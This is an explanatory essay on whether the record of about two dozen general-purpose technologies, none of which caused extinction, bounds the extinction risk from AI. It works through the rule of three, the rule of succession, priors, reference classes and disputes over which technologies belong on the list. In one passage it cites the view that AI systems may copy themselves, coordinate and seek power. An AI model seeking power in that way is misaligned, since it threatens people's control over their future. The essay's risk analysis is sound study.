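# Bounding extinction risk from the record of about two dozen general-purpose technologies

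## The argument from past technologies, and the terms it needs

A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, has uses across much of an economy and makes many further inventions possible. Economic historians have listed about 24, from the domestication of plants to modern biotechnology. Several made wars deadlier or helped diseases spread, but none killed everyone.

That record is the basis of an argument about artificial intelligence. About 24 technologies transformed the world, and none of them caused human extinction. AI is another technology of the same kind, so the chance that it will cause extinction is probably low. Extinction here means the death of all humans. It excludes disasters that kill fewer people and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them.

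Two standard statistical rules turn the record into numbers. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12 percent per technology, the highest chance of extinction that is still reasonably consistent with 24 technologies and no extinction. The rule of succession gives about a 4 percent (1 in 26) chance that the next technology causes extinction, for someone who began with no opinion about how dangerous such technologies are. A reader may fairly question whether a 4 percent chance of everybody dying is low.

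### What the figures mean

Suppose doctors give a new drug to 24 patients and none is harmed. The doctors want to know how risky the drug is for the twenty-fifth. Each of the 24 patients is a trial, meaning one occasion when the harm could have happened. In the argument about technology, each technology is a trial, and the harm is extinction.

Unlike the number of patients, the number of trials in the history of technology depends on how we choose to count them, and that choice can determine the result. *A toy model for technological existential risk* (Harling, 2020) borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. In Harling's version, most balls are harmless and a black one kills everybody. After n draws without a black ball, the rule of succession puts the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws at m/(n + m + 1). When n and m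 are large, this chance depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones.

Harling then tried several definitions of a draw. If each year since farming began is one draw, there are about 10,000 past draws and 100 in the coming century, which gives a 1 percent chance of extinction in that century. If only the last 250 years count, because most technology dates from then, the chance is 28 percent. Counting years of human life instead of calendar years gives 62 percent, since so many more people will be alive to invent things. Counting economic output gives 90 percent. These estimates differ only because of the definition of a draw, since all four use the same rule and the same history without extinctions. Counting by technology avoids part of this problem, because the next technology is one more draw, but it still requires deciding what counts as one technology.

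The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the risk per patient at which all 24 patients would have exactly a 5 percent chance of surviving, a threshold statisticians use by convention. That risk is 11.7 percent. If the drug killed one patient in five, the chance that all 24 would survive is about half of one percent, so the doctors can set that possibility aside. If it killed one in ten, just below the bound, all 24 would survive about 8 percent of the time. If it killed one in a hundred, 24 survivors would be the usual result.

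A perfectly harmless drug would also produce 24 healthy patients and the same 12 percent bound, so it is a mistake to read the bound as an estimate of the risk. It is also a mistake to conclude that the risk is 95 percent likely to be below 12 percent, because the calculation doesn't account for how plausible each level of risk was to begin with.

For that, the doctors need a prior, the set of probabilities they hold before they take the record into account. The posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. Real doctors would have a prior that strongly favoured safety, since they would hardly give the drug to anyone otherwise, and 24 healthy patients would shift it only a little. The rule of succession uses a much more pessimistic prior. This is the uniform prior, which treats every value of the unknown chance of harm from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so the drug has an even chance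 of harming the first patient. After 24 patients without harm, the chance of harming the next one is 1 in 26.

The prior matters so much because the record contains no human extinctions to outweigh it. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023), which collects historical frequencies that might serve as priors for the risk from superhuman AI, makes the same point about estimates from past inventions.

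The remaining term is reference class, the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency to apply to a new case. For the twenty-fifth patient, it might be everyone who has taken the drug, only those of the same age, or everyone who has taken any drug in the same chemical family. Starting from such a class is defensible even when it feels crude. Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on comparable cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case itself. Freitas-Groff also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency in some reference class, and then adjust it.

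AI belongs to many reference classes at once, and they give very different estimates. Freitas-Groff tried several. One was the arrival of a species much more intelligent than its neighbours, where the weighted average chance that another species dies out as a result was 6.7 percent. Another was the set of known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons, where the weighted average was about 0.005 percent. Across all the classes and all the ways of combining them, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics use the term "reference-class tennis" for debates in which each side keeps proposing the class it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a class is only a starting point for discussion. That seems right, and it applies equally to the class of 24 technologies.

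### Who argues from the record

The calculation with 24 technologies does not come from any single paper, and anyone with the historians' list and a statistics textbook can do it in a minute. Harling applied the rule of succession to invention in general. He had not seen the approach anywhere else, but he was not confident that it was new. Freitas-Groff later did a calculation closer to the 24-technology one, counting as trials only those inventions that might have seemed threatening.

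The informal version is far more common. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used it in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, and counted 11 since 1500, or about one every fifty years. All of them were epidemics, wars or famines. He reasoned that the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the risk far above that background rate, because people have developed many technologies and "none has caused a catastrophe" by his definition.

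This claim appears stronger than the one about extinction, since 1 percent of humanity is a much lower threshold than all of it. It is also easier to dispute. The table of catastrophes in Steinhardt's draft of the same post, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, includes the Second World War, which killed 3.1 percent of the world's population, and the First, which killed 1.1 percent. Steinhardt classifies them as war, not technology, but both were industrial wars, and someone who blamed the factories and railways would count the deaths against those technologies. The extinction claim avoids this problem of attribution because nothing has killed everyone.

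Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, appeals to a different record, that of past predictions of apocalypse, in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Palladium. After the First World War, he recounts, politicians and writers expected the next war to wipe out civilization. Later generations expected the same of nuclear fallout, then of overpopulation, exhausted mines and pollution, then of nuclear winter and global warming, and now many expect it of AI. None of the earlier predictions has come true. He thinks the public gives each apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then loses interest.

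Landau-Taylor's reference class consists of alarms, so a clean record in it bears on how far to trust people who raise them, whereas a clean record of technologies bears on how dangerous technologies are. The two classes also count trials differently. An invention that nobody feared is a trial only in the class of technologies, while several failed predictions about one invention, such as the nuclear bomb, are several trials in the class of alarms and at most one in the class of technologies. Landau-Taylor allows that technology may yet destroy civilization, and says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

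In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (September 2026), the political scientist John Mueller compares the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade to a series of failed prophecies, mostly about war. He adds that a forecaster who says 10 percent can always claim to have been "90 percent right" if everyone is still alive. That is a fair complaint about how hard such forecasts are to check, but it does not show that 10 percent is wrong. The record of 24 technologies cannot show that either, because a 10 percent risk per technology is below the upper bound.

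*On AI Doom*, another essay from 2026, replies to this argument by asking whether experts seriously feared extinction in each of the usual false alarms. Geneticists paused some work on recombinant DNA in 1974, but not because they thought it might end the species. The public panicked about the millennium bug and about black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but the physicists were not seriously worried. Climate scientists generally do not expect warming to kill everyone. That leaves nuclear weapons as the only real precedent, and diplomats worked for decades to prevent a nuclear war that still came close more than once.

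If this is right, the record of serious false alarms is very short. The point about diplomacy also matters for the record of technologies. A technology that did no fatal harm while thousands of people worked to contain it is a different sort of clean trial from one that could never have done any, because the containment may be what prevented the harm.

### Four assumptions

Anyone who moves from the 24 technologies to a figure for AI has to assume four things.

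1. The list is a fair sample of world-changing technologies. If the historians passed over the more dangerous inventions, both figures are too low, as they would be for a drug whose maker had picked the 24 healthiest volunteers.
2. One technology's outcome does not affect another's. If the outcomes hang together, 24 technologies amount to fewer than 24 separate trials and the true upper bound lies above 12 percent, as it would if all the patients came from one family.
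3. An extinction would have shown up in the record. If it could not have, then people looking back would find a clean record however dangerous the technologies had been, just as a hospital would if it kept files only on the patients who walked out.
4. AI resembles the technologies on the list in whatever it is that makes a technology able to kill everyone. If it does not, the figures may be perfectly sound for the 24 and still be no guide to AI, much as a trial on adults is a poor guide to the dose for a newborn.

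The third assumption is important, though it sounds like a technicality. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, raised it in a comment under Harling's post, noting that people cannot learn from an extinction that has happened because nobody is left. People disagree about whether this invalidates the inference or only weakens it.

The fourth matters most in practice, and informed people openly disagree about it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same family as electricity and the internet. They think its effects may be transformative, but they reject treating it as something like a separate species. For a reader who agrees with them, the 24 technologies are the obvious place to look for evidence about extinction risk from AI.

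Steinhardt also uses the record, but his position is closer to the opposing view. He argues that technology as such is no cause for alarm, then asks which technologies share properties with past causes of catastrophes and extinctions. Those causes were mostly large natural events, multiplying organisms that their victims had not adapted to, and groups of people who coordinated to get resources or power. He finds that AI has several of these properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, developers can train AI systems to coordinate, and the systems may seek power.

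Some technologies on the historians' list already involve organisms that reproduce, such as domesticated animals and the new organisms that biotechnology can produce. But none of these organisms also makes plans to acquire power, so the list has no close precedent for an AI system that did both.

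## Choosing a list of general-purpose technologies and counting it

The calculation requires a list of general-purpose technologies, and the usual one comes from research on economic growth. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1992 working paper, which a journal published in 1995. They thought that a few technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, had driven whole eras of growth, whereas most formal models of growth at the time represented all technology by a single number.

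The economic historian Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, lists the three criteria that define a general-purpose technology. It performs a general function that many industries need, engineers can keep improving it, and its adoption leads to further invention in the industries that use it. Electric motors are the standard example of the third. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how American factories at first used electric motors to turn shafts that drove whole groups of machines. In the 1920s, many firms instead gave each machine its own motor. This let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work, which was worth far more than the energy they saved.

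In 1998, Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw extended the idea to a much longer list, which included the water wheel, railways, lasers and ways of organizing work, such as the factory system. The count of 24 comes from their later book, *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005), in which they argue that such technologies have driven long-run growth and repeatedly transformed the West over the last 10,000 years. They set four criteria. A general-purpose technology is a single, recognizable technology. It begins with much room for improvement and comes to be widely used across the economy. It also has many uses and many spillover effects, meaning effects on activities beyond the one that first adopted it.

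The book defines technology broadly. Its definition, which Lipsey (2009) quotes in *Economic growth related to mutually interdependent institutions and technology*, covers all the ideas behind activities that create economic value, including knowledge of how to make products, carry out processes and organize production. The list therefore includes lean production, a Japanese method of manufacturing with little stock and little waste, as well as the wheel.

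### The 24 entries

The dates below are approximate, and some of them mark the period when a technology spread, not the moment of its invention.

| Technology | Date |
|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC |
| Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC |
| Bronze | 2800 BC |
| Iron | 1200 BC |
| Water wheel | Early Middle Ages |
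| Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century |
| Printing | 16th century |
| Factory system | Late 18th century |
| Steam engine | Late 18th century |
| Railways | Mid 19th century |
| Iron steamship | Mid 19th century |
| Internal combustion engine | Late 19th century |
| Electricity | Late 19th century |
| Automobile | 20th century |
| Airplane | 20th century |
| Mass production | 20th century |
| Computer | 20th century |
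| Lean production | 20th century |
| Internet | 20th century |
| Biotechnology | 20th century |
| *Twenty-fourth entry:* money, or nanotechnology | 9000–6000 BC, or 21st century |

The last row needs explaining because Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology* attributes a list of 24 to Lipsey and Carlaw, but its table has grown to 26 rows. The first 24 include money and end with biotechnology, and the last two are nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) and AI. The March 2022 version already had a footnote saying that the table had more than 24 rows and that the source of the additions was unclear. The book's own table appears to leave out money and to have nanotechnology as its 24th entry, which it places in the present century.

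*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a 2018 review of the field by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, describes nanotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology. Lipsey also separates technologies from institutions, by which he means established customs and practices as well as organizations. Money could easily be an institution in this sense.

The two candidates, money and nanotechnology, are very different as trials, because people have used money for thousands of years and nanotechnology has barely begun. In *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007) observed that researchers had sometimes assumed nanotechnology was general-purpose without documenting it. Their comparison of patents suggested that it is broad enough to qualify, but they thought the usual tests fitted a new technology poorly. Someone who uses the book's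 list therefore has 23 technologies with any real history. Using 23 instead of 24 raises the upper bound from 11.7 to 12.2 percent and the chance for the next technology from 3.8 to 4.0 percent, so the discrepancy hardly changes the result, though it is awkward for anyone citing the list.

AI cannot be one of the trials, because it is the case the argument is meant to predict. A few years ago, it was still unclear whether AI was a general-purpose technology at all. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) applied the book's four criteria to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found it hard to call them a general-purpose technology because they were not yet widely used in different fields and it was too early to know their spillover effects. The first objection quickly became outdated. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI now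 meets all three of the usual conditions: broad use, continuing improvement and strong links with other innovations.

The list's starting point is also open to dispute. Lipsey and Carlaw discuss five technologies from before 10,000 BC: spoken language, clothing, the mastery of fire, coil pottery and sharp-edged weapons. They treat these as foundations for the 24 and do not count them. Fire and weapons seem at least as relevant to human survival as lean production. Including all five would raise the count to 29 and lower the two figures to 9.8 and 3.2 percent.

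### Deciding what qualifies

The 2018 review uses six characteristics instead of the book's four criteria. Several of the six depend on complementarity, which here means progress in one technology makes another more valuable or easier to improve.

1. The technology develops together with those that support it. Engineers use computers to design chips, and the better chips go into new computers.
2. It makes many later inventions possible. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer led to the internet.
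3. Some of those inventions transform society and politics as well as the economy, as social media did.
4. It has no close substitutes. Most devices that run on electricity could not run on anything else.
5. It has many applications, or one very general application that most of the economy needs, such as transport by rail.
6. It starts out crude and grows more complex. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but people can argue about when the change came.

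Bekar and colleagues repeat a concession from the 2005 book that the difference between technologies with these characteristics and others is "a matter of degree", so some inventions will always fall just short. They argue that economists use inexact categories all the time. For example, the term "oligopoly", meaning an industry with only a few sellers, is useful even though nobody can name the exact number of firms at which an industry stops being one.

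That is a good defence of the concept, but it helps less with counting. The upper bound on extinction risk depends only on the number of technologies, so every borderline case changes it, whereas a theory of oligopoly doesn't depend on how many oligopolies there are.

The economic historian Alexander Field criticized the category of general-purpose technologies itself in 2011. He pointed out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, can have very large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and has changed very little. He also doubted that steam, electricity and computing had enough history in common to form one class.

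Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen fails the fourth characteristic because it has many close substitutes. Their theory is also consistent with other inventions, such as the cotton gin, having some of the same effects. They accept that steam, electricity and computing differ in many ways, but all three have the six characteristics, and they think these shared features are useful in models of growth.

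The reason for excluding the cotton gin is adequate for the list's original purpose, but it means that some inventions with very large effects are not on the list. The argument about extinction therefore needs a separate defence of its assumption that the 24 technologies are a fair sample.

Excluding the pen because it has substitutes is open to question. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) rejects the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no substitutes, because almost all of them have some. Even electricity, which everyone accepts as a general-purpose technology, had to compete with gas for British households in the 1930s. Without that requirement, the pen would have to be excluded on other grounds, such as its modest effect on society. It probably would be, but other technologies are harder to classify.

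The historian Joel Mokyr (2006) raised several of those harder cases in a review of the book. He asked why the wheel and the engine qualify but the ball bearing, the pulley and the lever do not. The list leaves out the screw, which almost any machine needs, but includes ships and printing presses, which each have essentially one output. He also wondered whether "factory production" was definite enough to count as a technique. The book distinguishes technologies from general principles, such as mechanical advantage, but it counts the knowledge of how to build a lever as a technology, so the distinction does not answer Mokyr's question about the lever.

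Steel is a stronger candidate than any of these. In *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, Graham and Iacopetta (2008) argue that it easily passes the three usual tests. Britain, France, Germany and Belgium together made about 125,000 tons of it in 1861 and 32 million tons in 1913. It went into machines, ships, buildings and household goods, and made lighter and faster engines possible. Graham and Iacopetta think scholars have neglected new materials in favor of new sources of energy and new forms of transport. The 24 include bronze and iron, so leaving out steel is hard to justify unless one treats it as a later form of iron.

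Lasers are a similar case. They were on the 1998 list and have all six characteristics according to the 2018 review, but they are not among the 24. This is probably because the 24 are meant to be *transforming* technologies, and lasers spread through hospitals, shops and observatories without forcing the economy to reorganize. Counting every widely used technology as a trial would add lasers, while requiring social upheaval might remove a few of the 24.

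### Shorter and longer lists

Some historians think the lists are already too long. David and Wright looked at the 1998 list and worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some entries might be branches of deeper breakthroughs. Nuvolari shares the worry and thinks the growing number of entries is a sign that economists lack a reliable way to identify the most important technologies.

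The 24 technologies might not all be separate trials, because some are closely related. Railways and iron steamships both used the steam engine. Early automobiles and airplanes mostly used the internal combustion engine, and the internet consists of connected computers. Smelting, bronze and iron could count as one long development in metalworking, and the factory system, mass production and lean production as one in the organization of factories. Merging each of these groups, and keeping money on the list, leaves 15 technologies. A historian might group them differently, so this count is only a rough illustration.

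One entry on a list can also be split into several. Nuvolari argues that the low-pressure steam engines of the eighteenth century and the high-pressure engines that followed depended on different bodies of knowledge, and that engineers resisted high-pressure engines more for intellectual reasons than technical ones. If that makes them two technologies, "the steam engine" counts as two trials.

Other authors use a different standard. Bekar and colleagues describe a division between scholars who recognize only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution and those who accept many more. The short list consists of steam, electricity and, less certainly, information and communications technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had allowed for "a handful" in every historical period. Bekar and colleagues prefer a broad list because they want to study how several such technologies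 interact, as biotechnology and computing do, which they couldn't do with a list of one technology per era.

Between these extremes, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) matches eight general-purpose technologies to the waves of industrial change since 1770: steam power, factories, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), by the economist Vernon Ruttan, discusses six: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear energy, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. Ruttan was studying how American military procurement had shaped technology, so his six are better understood as case studies than as a full count.

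The table applies both rules to these counts. The last column is 1/(n + 2), where n is the count.

| Count | Possible list | Upper bound at 95 percent confidence | Chance for the next technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steam, electricity, and information and communications technology | 63% | 20% |
| 6 | Ruttan's case studies | 39% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, since 1770 | 31% | 10% |
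| 15 | The 24 with related entries merged | 18% | 5.9% |
| 22 | The book's 24 without biotechnology and nanotechnology | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| 24 | The full list | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | A hypothetical list with much looser criteria | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Adding or removing one or two entries barely changes either figure, but changing what kind of thing belongs on the list can take it from three technologies to 100, which divides both figures by about 20. As in Harling's comparison of draws, only the definition of a trial has changed.

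A longer list is not necessarily better evidence. Reaching 100 entries would require including the screw, the pulley, the cotton gin and dozens of lesser inventions. Each would slightly lower the estimated extinction risk from AI, though hardly anyone would think AI safer because these inventions did not cause extinction. The technologies on the short list are comparable in scale to what many people expect from AI, but three cases are too few to rule out much.

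The shortest list has two entries, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that these changed human life on a higher level than any single technology, such as electricity. The two revolutions are the closest precedents for a reader who expects AI to bring a change of that size. Two trials without an extinction give an upper bound of 78 percent on the risk and a 25 percent chance of extinction from the next such change, so the record provides very little information about them.

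### What the economists were looking for

Lipsey and colleagues wrote their book to explain how the West became rich, and they did not consider danger when deciding which technologies to include. This is an advantage in one respect, since nobody can accuse them of choosing harmless inventions to make technology look safe.

The criteria for the list may favour safer technologies by accident. An invention qualifies only if it spreads through most of the economy, and governments try to stop the most dangerous inventions from spreading. The definition of technology also refers to activities that create economic value, which doesn't describe a bomb well.

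Nuclear weapons are the most obvious omission from the list. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that most people would agree nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, but that scholars do not generally class them or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies. Ruttan included nuclear energy, but the list of 24 does not. It includes lean production but leaves out the invention that people have most often feared would end civilization. Adding nuclear weapons as a twenty-fifth trial would only lower the upper bound to 11.3 percent, because both rules weight every entry equally, regardless of how dangerous it was. Lists of technologies chosen for their danger avoid this problem but are much shorter.

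A trial also has to be over before it can be counted as harmless. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) says that biotechnology "is emerging" as a general-purpose technology, and Bekar and colleagues used the same word for it eight years earlier. Counting it as harmless now would be like recording a patient in the drug example as unharmed on the day of the first dose. Leaving out both biotechnology and nanotechnology reduces the book's list to 22. A stricter reader might also leave out the computer and the internet, since both are recent and AI depends on them. That would leave 20 trials, giving an upper bound of 13.9 percent and a 4.5 percent chance for the next technology.

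It is hard to say when a technology's trial is over. Bekar and colleagues point out that a general-purpose technology rarely has a definite date of arrival or disappearance. The three-masted sailing ship has almost vanished and the Victorian steam engine survives in a few niches, but electricity still leads to new inventions after more than a century. If a trial ended only when people stopped using the technology, hardly any of the 24 would count. That standard is surely too strict, because it would treat farming, which people have survived for about 10,000 years, as no more complete a trial than genetic engineering, which is about 50 years old.

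## Computing an upper bound with the rule of three

Given a count of technologies, the upper bound takes four steps to compute. Let p be the chance that any one technology causes extinction, and assume for now that p is the same for every technology and that no technology's outcome affects another's.

1. The chance that one technology does not cause extinction is 1 − p.
2. The chance that n technologies in a row do not cause it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. With two technologies and a 10 percent risk from each, that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.
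3. This chance falls as p rises, so at one particular value of p it equals 5 percent. That value is the upper bound, and it satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
4. Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 24th root of 0.05 is about 0.8827, so the bound for 24 technologies is 0.1173, or 11.7 percent.

The rule of three replaces the root with a division. Taking natural logarithms of the equation in the third step gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is −2.996, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes np = 3. That makes p equal to 3/n, or 12.5 percent for 24 technologies.

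The rule of three gives a bound that is 0.8 of a percentage point too high. Nearly all of the error comes from replacing ln(1 − p) with −p, and hardly any from rounding 2.996 up to 3. The replacement drops the terms −p²/2, −p³/3 and so on, which matter when p is around 12 percent. The error is roughly 4.5/n² for n trials, so with 100 trials it shrinks to 0.05 of a point. With very few trials the rule is useless. For three technologies it gives 100 percent, where the exact bound is 63 percent, and for two it gives 150 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

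Doctors made the rule popular because they often have to judge a treatment from a short run of patients without complications. It became well known through a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The article's examples of clean records included a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also cites a 1981 note by the statistician T. A. Louis.

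Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three by applying it to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

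A bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to 25 patients, so the series was about as informative as the record of 24 technologies. Eypasch and colleagues thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix on the basis of single studies like these. They recommended the rule of three for more than 30 patients, but noted that even with 20 it gives a bound of 15 percent, compared with the exact 14 percent.

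### Other levels of confidence

Replacing the 5 percent threshold in the third step with 10 percent gives the upper bound at 90 percent confidence, which is 9.1 percent for 24 technologies. Replacing it with 1 percent gives the bound at 99 percent confidence, which is 17.5 percent. Higher confidence always requires a higher bound, because a higher bound is less likely to understate the risk.

A statistics program given 0 events in 24 trials may report an upper limit of 14.2 percent instead of 11.7. The higher figure comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that gives both a lower and an upper limit. It divides the permitted 5 percent error equally between the two, so the upper limit solves (1 − p)^24 = 0.025. When no events have happened, the lower limit is zero and the true risk cannot be below it, so half of the permitted error goes unused. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95%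 confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an interval labelled 95 percent then provides 97.5 percent confidence. Both figures are valid, but anyone comparing two records with no events should use the same method for both.

### How probable the clean record is

The bound is one point on the curve given by the formula in the second step, and the whole curve is more informative than the bound alone.

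| Risk of extinction per technology | Chance of 24 technologies and no extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 11.7% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | About 6 in 100 million |

The record is overwhelming evidence against a 50 percent risk of extinction from each new technology, but it barely distinguishes between low risks. A record with no extinctions is only about 1.2 times as probable if the risk per technology is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent.

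The table assumes that every technology is equally dangerous, which is implausible for technologies as different as writing and biotechnology. The bound holds without this assumption if the outcomes are independent and the bound refers to the *average* risk. For a given average, unequal risks make a clean record slightly less likely. For example, two technologies with a 10 percent risk each leave an 81 percent chance of survival, while one with a 20 percent risk and one with no risk leave an 80 percent chance. So if the average risk across the 24 technologies was above 11.7 percent, the chance of a clean record was below 5 percent, however unevenly the risk was spread.

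A low average risk does not rule out a high risk from one technology, however. If 23 of the technologies were harmless and the other had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of a clean record would also have been 5 percent, though the average risk would be only 4 percent. The record therefore cannot show that all 24 were reasonably safe, and someone who suspects that AI is unusually dangerous will care more about the worst technology than the average one.

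### Two ways to misread the bound

The more common mistake is to treat the 12 percent upper bound as an estimate of the risk. An example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand shows how much the two can differ. A contrast agent that radiologists had long used to make parts of the body easier to see in scans caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. When a new agent came into use, none of the first 167 patients had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. But 167 patients without a reaction are no reason to think the new agent was probably 12 times as dangerous.

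Winkler and colleagues worked out what a doctor might reasonably expect instead. Their doctor starts by assuming that the new agent is about as risky as the old one, and is 95 percent sure that it is no more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, this doctor would put the chance of one in the next patient at 0.022 percent, about an eightieth of the 1.8 percent bound. Part of that gap arises because 0.022 percent is an estimate, while the bound is an upper limit. The doctor's own upper limit, which the risk is 95 percent likely to be below, is 0.11 percent, still only about a sixteenth of the bound. This remaining difference comes from the doctor's starting assumptions, because both calculations use the same patients.

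Using the upper bound as the estimate, in order to err on the side of caution, can make a risk look smaller than it is. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, a newborn named Casey tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave a false alarm. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 0.023 percent. Using this figure as the actual rate gives a 1.8 percent chance that Casey had the disorder, while a more realistic rate, based on what experts knew about the test, gives 5.3 percent. The bound makes the disorder seem about a third as likely because the higher the rate of false alarms, the more likely it is that any given positive result is false.

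The bound on technological risk could mislead people in a similar way. Someone who mistook the 12 percent bound for the usual risk of a world-changing invention might conclude that a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI was normal.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out another problem: when people combine several bounds, the pessimism in the rule of three compounds beyond the intended 5 percent. Suppose someone divides the 24 technologies into the 11 that came before the factory system, counting money, and the 13 from the factory system onwards. The exact bounds are 24 percent for the older group and 21 percent for the newer one. Each is the risk at which its group would have a 5 percent chance of a clean record. If both risks were that high, the chance of a clean record in both groups would be 5 percent of 5 percent, or 1 in 400.

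Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote that after n patients without the event "we can be 95% confident" that its chance is at most 3 in n. In statistics, "confidence" describes how often a method gives correct answers over many uses. It does not mean a 95 percent probability that the risk is below the bound, though the usual wording encourages this second, subtler misreading.

If 24 trials produce no harm, the upper bound on the risk is 11.7 percent. This bound is too low only if the true risk is higher, and then a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. When the record contains some harm, a similar formula gives a higher bound. Someone who always follows this method will therefore state a bound that is too low for at most 5 percent of the records they examine.

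That guarantee covers all records, but a person looking at a clean record wants to know how often the bound is right for clean ones. Suppose a company tests 1,000 drugs on 24 patients each. Unknown to the company, 990 of the drugs harm one patient in five, and the other 10 harm one in a hundred. About five of the dangerous drugs will produce a clean record by luck, and about eight of the safer ones will produce one too. The company will state the 11.7 percent bound for all 13 drugs and be wrong about five of them, or nearly 40 percent. The guarantee still holds across all 1,000 drugs. The bound is also too low, at 18.3 percent, for the 28 or so dangerous drugs that harm exactly one patient in the test, but that brings the total to only about 33 errors in 1,000, which is below 5 percent. If nearly all of the drugs had been safe, the bound would have been right for almost every clean record.

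For technologies, a prior has to supply the missing information about how common dangerous ones are. With the uniform prior, the misreading happens to be almost correct, since there is then a 95 percent probability that the risk is below 11.3 percent. Winkler and colleagues cite a shortcut for this bound, 3/(n + 1), which gives 12 percent.

### How many clean trials a lower bound needs

The same equation shows how long a clean record must be to support a given claim of safety. Solving it for n gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up to the next whole number.

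| Upper bound at 95 percent confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Getting the bound below 10 percent would require only five more technologies than the list contains, but each further tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many technologies in total. Seven entries on the list date from the twentieth century. At that rate, the 275 additional technologies needed for a bound of 1 percent would take almost 4,000 years to arrive, and those needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take more than 400,000 years.

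This is a limit on what counting can establish, and people often have better reasons for thinking that something is safe. Almost everyone believes that railways had less than a 1 percent chance of killing everybody, because they know what trains can do. They would believe it even if railways were the only technology on the list. Anyone who thinks the average risk from past technologies was well below 1 percent is probably relying on this kind of knowledge, even if they also cite the clean record. A similar judgement about AI would have to rest on knowledge of AI.

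### Twenty-four safe flights

The first 24 flights of NASA's space shuttle, about as many as there are technologies on the list, all returned safely. On the twenty-fifth, in January 1986, a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of the solid rocket boosters, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone on board.

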